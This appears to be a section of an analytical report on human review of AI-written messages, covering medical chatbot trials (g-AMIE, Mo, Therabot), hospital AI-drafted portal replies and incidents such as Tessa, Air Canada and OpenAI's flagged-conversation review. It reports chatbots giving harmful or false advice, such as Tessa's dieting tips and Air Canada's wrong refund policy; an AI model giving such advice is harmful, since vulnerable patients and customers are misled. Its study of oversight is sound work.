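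This prevents g-AMIE from falsely reassuring a patient during the chat, as long as the filter works. But an urgent case might wait in the queue. On a strict reading of the rules, even telling the man with chest pain to call an ambulance might count as individual advice. A clinic using this design would need an exception for emergencies, or an alarm that brings in a doctor at once.

In the trial, actors played 60 invented cases. Each actor went through the same case three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group had 20 primary care doctors with about five years' experience or less, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message.

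Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the results without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted the chat. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 doctors rated the chats, the notes and messages before and after editing, and the reviewing doctors' decisions.

| Share of the 60 cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced doctors |
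|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the chat | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Editing improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Favourable rating for the overall result after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Raters scored g-AMIE's text both before and after doctors edited it, a comparison missing from the experiments with oncologists and ophthalmologists. The results provide little evidence that a doctor's edits improve an AI's draft. Editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four cases and worsened them in 13. The raters found no statistically significant improvement in the appropriateness of its diagnoses or plans.

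One reason may be that g-AMIE left less to improve. Its first-listed diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 63% and 53% for the two human groups, according to an automated comparison with the correct answers. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that the reviewing doctors and the raters had different purposes. Some edits were for billing or record-keeping and wouldn't have improved the diagnosis.

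Average quality ratings can also obscure the edits that matter most for safety. In both the g-AMIE and human groups, the reviewing doctors often added a missing test or told the patient to seek more urgent care. The average rating would barely change even if one such addition in 60 saved a life.

The ratings of the reviewing doctors' decisions are more worrying. The raters approved of the decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in fewer of the human groups' cases. When they objected, it was usually because the doctor hadn't edited the notes properly. The reviewing doctors were experienced, had supervised colleagues before, and had the transcript beside the draft. The trial doesn't show how many of the faulty decisions would have injured a real patient, so we can't use this result to calculate how often reviewers catch harmful messages.

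The doctors seem to have been better at correcting g-AMIE's factual errors. In one note, g-AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that the doctors consistently corrected errors like this. This is consistent with the emissions experiment, in which people caught simple slips more easily than errors of judgment.

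The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no special training in withholding advice and normally give it. Vedadi and colleagues say the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Individual advice is also hard to identify. Three people who labelled replies from older AMIE chats agreed only 80% of the time, and in this trial a single rater judged each case.

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and most doctors don't usually see patients by text chat, so the time saved compared with an ordinary visit could be quite different. The doctors spent slightly longer reviewing g-AMIE's cases than those from the human groups, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, they described the editing as hard work and said they wanted more ways to contact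 the patient directly.

### Fifteen minutes to rate a message

*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial of Mo, a chatbot that advises real patients in the medical chat service of the French health insurer Alan. Patients saw Mo's messages before a doctor had reviewed them, but a general practitioner had to rate each message within 15 minutes after Mo sent it. The doctor could stop Mo at any time, or choose a rating that hid the message and required the doctor to take over. After every completed chat, the doctor had to read the whole exchange and write to the patient.

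Mo first sorted the 1,566 incoming conversations and classified 41% as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress. The researchers randomly chose about half of the remaining 926 for Mo to offer help. Of the patients offered help, 340 accepted and 298 completed their chats.

The doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three (0.2%). Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. In one chat, the doctor reported potentially dangerous inaccuracies, but no doctor rated any chat dangerous overall.

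A doctor could meet the fifteen-minute deadline for every message and still not see the first one until the chat had ended. Patients typically replied to Mo in about a minute, and Mo answered within seconds. A completed chat contained about four messages from Mo, so a typical one could be over in five or six minutes.

Lizée and colleagues give the time limit but not how quickly the doctors rated the messages. If the doctors usually took a minute, Mo had something close to live supervision, but if they took ten, hiding a message would mostly have removed something the patient had already read. The doctor's compulsory message at the end may have been a better safeguard than the hide button, because it gave every patient who finished a chat a chance to receive a correction.

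The doctors' ratings have the same weakness as those in the oncology experiment, because the person responsible for catching errors also decided whether there had been any. Ratings of whole chats also excluded the 42 patients who dropped out, some perhaps because Mo was unhelpful.

Lizée and colleagues also included a comparison group of patients who talked only to doctors, but they compared the two groups on patients' satisfaction and how quickly people replied, not on medical errors. The comparison therefore can't show whether Mo was as safe as doctors working alone. Those doctors made some mistakes. For example, one offered no options or referral to a patient in psychological distress. Alan paid for the study and employed most of the researchers, which is another reason to want independent ratings of both groups.

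### Contacting people after the chatbot has replied

The Therabot trial studied people with mental health problems, whom the AMIE and Mo trials had largely excluded. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes 106 participants across the United States who had major depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. They talked to Therabot on their phones, and clinicians monitored its replies.

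Staff intervened 28 times, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They did so 15 times for safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* adds that the clinicians contacted the participants in both kinds of case.

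Only the 13 corrections concern mistakes by the AI. In the other 15 cases, staff may have been responding to what the participant had written, and Therabot's reply could have been good. These contacts show that a reviewer can also notice when someone is in danger and arrange help that a chatbot can't provide. A hit rate for harmful messages would not measure this benefit.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that Therabot's participants sent an average of 260 messages over four weeks, or roughly 27,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. The doctors supervising Mo hid about one message in 420. The lower rate doesn't show that Therabot was safer, because staff had to contact the participant to correct a reply and may have done so only for more serious errors. Mo's doctors could hide a message with a tap, although they then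 had to take over the chat. Even they rated 15 times as many messages poor as they hid.

It is also unclear how quickly Therabot's staff acted. Vedadi and colleagues write that clinicians could take over a conversation "within minutes", but this describes what the arrangement allowed rather than how long the 28 interventions took. Speed would have mattered most for the participants who expressed suicidal thoughts.

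Participants used Therabot for an average of 6.18 hours each, or more than 600 hours in total. Watching every conversation live, with one supervisor per chat as in the AMIE trial, would have required about four full-time staff for four weeks, even if the conversations were spread evenly over working hours. Reading transcripts is faster, but reviewers then see harmful replies later.

Even so, the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls Therabot's human oversight the most rigorous of any system it covers. Most of the other studies in the review reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

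Some smaller pilots used automatic alerts to prompt staff to review conversations. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that its therapy chatbot triggered no alerts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert, and a clinician reviewed every alert but didn't need to phone anyone. The developers had designed the alerts to be very sensitive, and the pilot had excluded people at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts. The lack of phone calls is therefore reassuring about those participants, but it provides little evidence about how the system would perform with people in crisis.

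## Records of AI-drafted replies in routine health care

Several hospitals have let clinicians use AI drafts in their everyday work. Their systems can keep the patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent, for far more exchanges than any trial has covered. But few people check the replies afterwards, so we can learn much more from these records about what clinicians do with drafts than about how often a harmful message reaches a patient.

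### How a draft reaches the clinician

Patients write through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at a large Dutch hospital. Software first sorts each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then writes a draft from the instructions for that category, the patient's message and selected facts from the patient's record. The clinician sees the draft beside the message and chooses whether to start from it or from a blank page. The hospital deliberately provided no way to send a draft immediately, so clinicians have to open it first even if they change nothing.

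The AI may have very little information about the patient. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University in which the AI received a patient's age, allergies, pharmacy and future appointments when it answered a general message. It received medication lists and recent test results only for messages about paperwork, prescriptions or results. The hospital set these limits because of privacy, cost and the model's technical constraints. Under the same rules, an AI answering the man with chest pain would have information about his new tablets only because he mentioned them, and it would have none about any earlier heart trouble.

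Two physicians rated 201 of the Ohio drafts, none of which went to patients. They found only strengths in 53, only weaknesses in 55 and a mixture in the rest. Among 56 drafts that handled information badly in reply to general messages, 34 didn't address what the patient needed to know and 11 were wrong. The physicians saw no more of the patient's record than the AI did, so they could have missed errors that the record would have revealed.

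Giving the AI more of the record can help. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) report that at UCHealth, a Colorado health system, they gave the AI the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note, which made some drafts useful. But the drafts still didn't account for the kind of clinic sending the reply. When a patient described a thin liquid trickling from one nostril, the draft mentioned a possible leak of fluid from around the brain. English and colleagues thought this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but was irrelevant to the clinic that received the message.

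Every UCHealth draft also included a line telling the patient that the reply was "automatically generated and then edited by" a named member of staff. This discloses more than a relay would. But because the line is already in the draft, a clinician who sends the draft unchanged still tells the patient that they edited it.

### How often clinicians use and edit drafts

Clinicians do not use most of the replies that AI drafts for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live use. Three of the seven reported average use rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, with the rate rising from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions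 to the AI. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in live pilots.

These percentages don't all have the same denominator. The 12% is from UCHealth, where staff used 2,596 of the 21,323 drafts the AI wrote. If the AI drafts an answer to every message, as it did in New York, its answer to a patient's "thank you" counts as an unused draft even when no reply was needed. Clinicians may therefore start their replies from a draft more often than the percentage suggests.

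The Dutch figures show a different problem, because a clinician can start from a draft and then delete it. Clinicians there started 529 of 919 replies (58%) from a draft, but 302 of those replies matched the draft by less than 10% on a measure of shared words. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept a substantial part of the draft. Use also varied by specialty. Orthopaedic staff started all 27 of their replies from a draft, while oncologists did so for 15 of 70.

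Clinicians send few drafts almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts used went out nearly as the AI wrote it. Tutors in the Eedi trial, by contrast, sent about three quarters of drafts unchanged. The tutors had a student waiting and easier messages to check, while clinicians could write a reply from scratch whenever a draft looked unpromising.

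The clinicians who use drafts most may be less inclined than others to doubt them. In Afshar and colleagues' pilot, use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up period after 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians. At UCHealth, 8 of 12 nurses agreed that the tool carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. The nurses could be right, because they probably answer simpler messages. They could also be less likely to notice errors, as people with favourable views of AI were in the emissions experiment.

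Drafts can also change who checks the replies. Nine of the 12 UCHealth nurses said they could deal with more messages without forwarding them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a similar shift towards support staff in New York. A nurse who would once have passed the chest-pain message to a doctor might now answer it herself from a draft. To judge whether patients are safer, a hospital would have to compare her edited draft with both the unedited draft and the reply a doctor would have written.

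### Errors in used and discarded drafts at Stanford

The most detailed records come from Stanford Health Care. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues collected 246,588 message threads from October 2024 to January 2025 for *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025). Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 146,681 sets, each with a patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's reply. They then compared the drafts clinicians used with the discarded ones in a sample of 1,570 messages from 11 specialties.

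A language model first decided whether each draft contained any error and, if so, chose from a list of 59 types that physicians and another AI model had drawn up together. To help it judge, the researchers gave it up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. The error types ranged from missed emergencies to a lack of empathy, so a draft with an error was often not harmful.

| | Drafts | Errors | Errors per draft |
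|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the clinician | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

The drafts clinicians used averaged 60% fewer errors than the ones they didn't use, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Clinicians evidently preferred the better drafts, although they may have been choosing by length or tone and avoided errors as a side effect.

Clinicians discarded 92% of the drafts, and those drafts contained 96% of the errors. Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 92% of the errors. Most of the protection therefore came from how rarely clinicians used the drafts, and it would shrink if they used them more.

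Clinicians seem to have been best at avoiding obvious faults. Drafts that didn't fully answer the patient's question were 8.0 percentage points less common among used drafts than among discarded ones. The difference was 4.0 points for drafts that lacked empathy, 2.4 for drafts containing another patient's data, and 2.3 for drafts that greeted the patient by the wrong name. In a group of 132, a difference of 2.3 points is about three drafts, so the result for wrong names is much less certain than the one for incomplete answers.

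Some subtler errors were slightly more common among the used drafts. Chen and colleagues had expected subtle errors to be missed more easily than obvious ones, which fits the earlier experiments on omissions, but very few drafts are involved, and one draft in 132 is 0.76 percentage points. The table gives the smallest number of drafts that would produce each reported increase, assuming the percentages are shares of drafts.

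| Error | Increase among used drafts | Used drafts with the error, of 132 | Discarded drafts with the error, of 1,438 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed need for more urgent care | 1.1 points | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong guideline or standard of care | 0.9 points | 2 | 9 |
| No advice on what to do if things get worse | 0.4 points | 1 | 5 |
| Possible diagnoses left out | 0.3 points | 1 | 6 |

If eight drafts with a missed need for urgent care were scattered at random among the 1,570, two or more would land in the used group about one time in seven. Of the 59 error types, these four were also among those with the largest increases, and with so many types, some would increase by chance. The study doesn't state whether the percentages are shares of drafts or of errors. If they are shares of errors, the evidence is weaker still, because one error among the 36 in used drafts would be 2.8 percentage points, more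 than any of the increases.

### How accurate the automated checker was

With so few drafts, a few wrong labels could produce or hide the whole effect. To test the checker, a physician labelled the errors in 100 of the drafts, about half of which the checker had flagged. Using the 59 error types, the physician assigned 102 labels. The checker found 59 of these labels (a sensitivity of 0.578) and added 75 that the physician had not assigned (a precision of 0.44). If that precision applied equally to every type, three or four of the six labels in the "used" column above would be wrong.

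The checker did better when it only had to name one of five broad areas, with a sensitivity of 0.644 and a precision of 0.595. It also did better than a version without the past replies, which found only 30 of the physician's 102 labels. But it found faults in clinical reasoning in only 36 of the 100 drafts, compared with the physician's 54, and communication problems in 32, compared with the physician's 16. It probably undercounted the clinical errors that matter most for safety and overcounted faults of style.

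These mistakes affect the counts more than the comparison between used and discarded drafts. If the checker missed the same share of errors in both groups, the used drafts would still look better by about the same proportion. But it may have missed a larger share in the used drafts, because clinicians probably preferred drafts that read well, and a clinical error in a well-written draft could be harder for both clinicians and a language model to spot.

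The past replies could also cause the checker to miss omissions. They came from the same physicians and departments, so if those clinicians seldom told patients when to seek urgent help, a draft without that advice would look normal. Only one physician labelled the 100 drafts, so we don't know how often a second one would have disagreed. The oncologists in the earlier experiment often gave different clinical advice in reply to the same message.

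### What patients received

The Stanford comparison covers only drafts, and clinicians who used a faulty draft may have corrected it before sending. They might have added the right advice to both drafts that missed a need for urgent care. Some clinicians may also have discarded a good draft and written a reply that left the advice out. The researchers had the final replies in their archive but didn't run the checker on them. A physician could compare the 132 used drafts with the final replies in a few hours and count the errors the clinicians had removed.

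Hu and colleagues list the main findings of the seven live studies, and none of these findings is a rate of errors in sent replies. Hong and colleagues had the final replies to 42 messages, but their reported results concern how usable the drafts were. In the other studies, researchers mostly counted how many drafts clinicians used, timed the clinicians' work or asked them what they thought of the tool.

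Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues come closer because they compared each draft with the message the patient received, but they compared only the words. Where clinicians kept a substantial part of a draft, the median overlap was 86%. Overlap is a poor measure of safety, because adding "call an ambulance now" to the chest-pain draft would barely change it, and rewriting a harmless greeting could change it more.

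The only AI draft and clinician's reply printed in full show an edit that mattered. A patient who had recently had norovirus was going to send in a stool sample. The draft suggested waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, but the clinician's reply said four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest their results imply safe use, but they didn't measure clinical errors in the drafts or the replies. A clinician who trusted every draft completely would produce an even higher overlap between the two.

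The live records also come mostly from models that were several generations old by 2026. Cao and colleagues later compared drafts for cancer patients and found that newer systems had improved most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness. Stanford's clinicians most clearly avoided drafts that were incomplete or lacked empathy. If newer drafts have fewer of these faults, clinicians will probably use more drafts, including some that are empathetic and complete but wrong.

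### Time saved and time spent

Hospitals usually introduce AI drafts to save staff time, but the time staff spend on a draft also limits how well they can check it. The Dutch hospital's records divide the time for each reply into two stages, before the clinician started writing and from then until sending. The table gives the median time for each stage, so the stages don't add up exactly to the totals.

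| | Started from a blank page | Started from a draft, kept little | Started from a draft, kept more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept much of the draft started writing 19 seconds later than those who began with a blank reply, but they wrote faster and finished four seconds sooner overall. The 19 seconds is about enough time to read a 53-word draft (13 seconds) and think about it for another six. Some clinicians may have done more of their checking while they edited. Saving four seconds is hardly a reason to use the tool, although patients got longer replies for the same effort.

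*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* found much the same among 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Those with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. The longer reading is mildly encouraging for safety, since it suggests that physicians weren't simply passing drafts on. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, reading and writing times didn't change, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing.

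In the New York study, replies that began as drafts had a 6.76% shorter turnaround, a saving TechTarget puts at about 20 seconds. But clinicians chose which drafts to use, and they may have used them for messages that were quicker to answer anyway. The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Stern, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample doesn't remove this kind of bias.

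Reading unneeded drafts could easily cancel the time saved. The AI wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The researchers estimate that reading the draft as well as the patient's message adds 135% to the reading time. Suppose a clinician receives 100 messages, answers 20 and uses a draft for four of those. At 20 seconds each, the four drafts save her 80 seconds. If a message normally takes 30 seconds to read, a draft adds about 41, so reading two drafts she doesn't use would cancel the saving. She can avoid this by ignoring drafts, which does no harm, or by reading them quickly, which weakens the check on the ones she sends.

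### Testing drafts against old messages

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth estimated how much editing AI drafts would need, using 146,000 past conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. They set aside 144,000 for training and drew their test messages from the remaining 2,000. The hospital had not used their models to answer patients, so no clinician edited a draft during real work.

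They had AI models draft replies and compared each one with a reply that a clinician had written. A separate model matched the two sentence by sentence. It estimated precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that was already in the draft. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. On 300 real patient messages, the smaller models that a hospital could run itself averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on how the researchers had adapted them.

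A good draft can still get a low score. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message quite differently, and a busy one would probably accept a reasonable draft that she wouldn't have written herself. The score therefore overstates how much clinicians would edit in practice, and it doesn't measure how many errors they would miss.

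The Dartmouth news release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The researchers didn't time anyone, and the release lists actual editing time as a subject for future work. One of them, the physician Tim Burdick, guesses that a draft would help clinicians substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

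The finding most relevant to safety is that 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special adaptation. Of those drafts, 89% included a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. The test conditions may explain some of this gap, since two of the three sets of replies were written by paid clinicians who had more time than usual and followed a list of themes that included asking questions. Adapting the models narrowed the gap considerably, and with the best method 29% of drafts included questions about symptoms.

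In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician asked in reply whether she could be pregnant. The draft could anchor a reviewer on the drug and diet, much as the chest-pain draft could anchor a reviewer on the tablets.

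## Incident reports from chat services

Incident reports describe one alarming message or decision in detail and leave out the ordinary conversations around it. Hospital records cover many thousands of ordinary exchanges, but few people have checked whether the replies were safe.

We can't use such reports to estimate how often human review succeeds. If a nurse adds "call an ambulance" to the chest-pain draft, newspapers don't report it. The total number of conversations is also usually unknown, so a single failure could be one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Robert Levenson expects chatbots to mishandle some suicidal or violent users, and warns that people tend to give dramatic events too much weight. Incident reports are more useful for finding where a particular check failed.

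### Koko's AI drafts for peer supporters

In October 2022, the mental health service Koko let its users send each other replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. According to a news report reproduced on downes.ca, one user writes a few sentences about a problem and another replies with a short message. Both are anonymous. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that, during the test, the user replying could ask for an AI draft and then edit, send or reject it.

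Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the test on Twitter in January 2023. He said it covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, though the two news reports differ on whether helpers used the AI for all of those messages or only had the option. He also said people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved to "well under a minute".

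Like the empathy scores in the HAILEY trial, these ratings and the faster responses don't show that the messages were safe. At normal reading speed, a helper needs about 30 seconds to read a 60-word post and a 60-word draft, which leaves little time to consider whether the draft suits the person. Koko formally had approval before sending, because a helper had to send each message, but some helpers may have only relayed the drafts. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* quotes a thread in which Morris described the arrangement as "humans supervising the AI as needed".

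The helpers were also less qualified than the reviewers in most of the trials described earlier. Koko introduced them to users as "not therapists, not counselors, just people like you". The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that peer support can work very well when the supporters have had suitable training, which Koko's users don't get.

Morris gave two explanations for ending the test. In his Twitter thread, he wrote that the messages no longer worked once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. He then told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, and that every AI-assisted message had a note disclosing the AI's help. He said the company had stopped after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile".

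Neither explanation mentions a harmful message. That is only weak evidence that no message did harm, because a recipient who was harmed might never have connected the harm with an anonymous reply. Koko also ran the test without approval from an ethics board, which would probably have asked how the company planned to detect harm. Torous added that failed experiments in this industry tend to go unpublished, so the public record may be missing the tests that went worst.

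### Therapists who pass on a chatbot's replies

A qualified therapist should be a much better reviewer than an untrained helper, provided they actually review the text. *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, by Al-Sibai, summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation that found therapists using ChatGPT and similar models for tasks including answering clients' emails and messages. One client said of a therapist, "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT."

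We don't know how many therapists pass on a chatbot's words to clients. A survey by BACP, a British professional association for counsellors and psychotherapists, found that 11.6% of practitioners had used AI in their work, but that figure includes those who researched ideas for client work or recommended AI to clients for support between sessions.

The clients' complaints are mainly about secrecy and lost trust, not dangerous advice, and they cover only therapists who got caught. Clients will rarely suspect a therapist who reads an AI draft carefully and rewrites it in their own style, or one who copies out a plausible but wrong answer. Therapists can change whatever they like, unlike the speakers in the echoborg experiments, who had to repeat a chatbot's words, but clients cannot tell whether they did.

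### Tessa's dieting advice

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa that had given dieting advice. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned.

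The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues had designed Tessa to prevent such an answer. It was meant to choose from a limited set of replies written by experts, because the designers didn't consider AI ready for people at risk of eating disorders. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could generate new replies, and users began receiving replies that the experts hadn't written. Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it, and in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* she said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

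Pre-written replies can also do harm if they appear at the wrong moment. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" An expert approving the script would have had no reason to object to that sentence, because the fault is only visible next to the user's message. Tessa's designers knew that the scripted version had problems. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of them, along with the team's solutions.

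A specialist reviewer would very probably have stopped the dieting advice. Tessa's first answer, which offered resources for "healthy eating habits", alarmed Maxwell before Tessa had mentioned calories. A reviewer without Maxwell's knowledge might well have approved it. As she said, it "might sound benign to the general listener", since many people who want to lose weight hear similar advice. The reviewer would have to know why ordinary advice is dangerous for this particular reader. A lack of such background knowledge also let most of the harder errors through in the emissions experiment.

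NEDA's helpline staff probably knew this, but NEDA was closing the helpline as it promoted Tessa. According to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, NEDA decided to close it after the helpline's employees had voted to unionise.

In practice, outsiders reviewed Tessa's answers. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders organisation, in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. That wording soon disappeared. Cass's founder said NEDA reported a second unsuitable answer in early 2023 and that Cass dealt with it immediately, but Thompson told Michigan Public she didn't know which event he meant.

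NEDA therefore knew of at least one bad reply seven months before it withdrew Tessa, but the fix at the time removed only one piece of text and left the chatbot running. A reviewer who regularly read samples of Tessa's conversations might have recognised a pattern sooner. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Both women worked in the field and could recognise bad advice. We don't know how many people with eating disorders received similar advice and followed it.

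### Air Canada's refund advice

A chatbot's false statement about an airline's refund policy is less dangerous, but *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, provides an unusually complete record of one. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

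Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

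An employee who knew the refund policy would have seen the mistake at once, and one who didn't could have found it by opening the link. But a hurried reviewer might have taken the link as a sign that the answer was reliable and approved it without checking.

Moffatt spoke to an employee by phone the same day to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after travel. Without seeing the chatbot conversation, the employee may not have known there was an error to correct. Offering customers a person to talk to is therefore a different safeguard from having a person check the chatbot.

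Reviewing the chatbot's message after it was sent could have prevented part of the loss. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket on the day of the chat and the return ticket five days later. A correction in between would have given Moffatt the chance to request the lower fare before paying for the return. Air Canada didn't admit to "misleading words" until almost three months after the chat, when Moffatt sent a screenshot.

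Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so we don't know whether the answer came from a script or a language model. A reviewer could have corrected a scripted answer for every later customer by reading it carefully once before launch, but would have had to catch the error each time if a model wrote a new answer for each customer.

### How staff come to read flagged chats

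Companies with general-purpose chatbots have far too many conversations for people to read them all. OpenAI, for example, which has hundreds of millions of users, uses software to flag conversations that may break its rules, and staff then read some of them. These reviewers decide whether the user has broken the rules and whether the company should tell the police. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, described the process in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. It amounts to review after sending for flagged conversations and full automation for the rest.

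The reviewer's task also differs from checking a draft, because the danger may lie in what the user plans to do, even if every reply from the AI is acceptable. Therabot's staff sometimes faced the same situation, but their users were trial participants, whom they could contact.

For this kind of review to prevent harm, the software has to flag the conversation, the staff have to recognise the danger, and somebody has to take a step that works. If s, h and a are the chances of success at each stage, given success at the one before, the overall chance is

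s × h × a

If each of the three stages has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is about 51%. Even if staff learned to recognise every dangerous conversation they read, the overall chance would rise only to 64%. The first two stages are detection and the third is action, and improving one can't make up for a complete failure in another.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI staff had read some of her conversations with ChatGPT eight months earlier.

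Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that a mass shooting suspect had described violent scenarios involving guns over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees examined them. Some thought the conversations pointed to a real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so. The company's leaders decided against a report, and OpenAI banned the account instead. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI later confirmed it had considered going to the police.

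Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but according to O'Leary, the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The table shows how far each account got.

| Stage | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI identify it before the attack? | Yes, in June 2025 | No |
| Did staff recognise a credible threat? | Disputed | They had no chance to |
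| What did the company do before the attack? | Banned the account, but did not tell the police | Nothing |

The second account is a clear failure to detect. It also shows a drawback of banning people. A ban stops a user from getting more help through that account, but it also ends the conversation staff could watch and does nothing about the person's plans.

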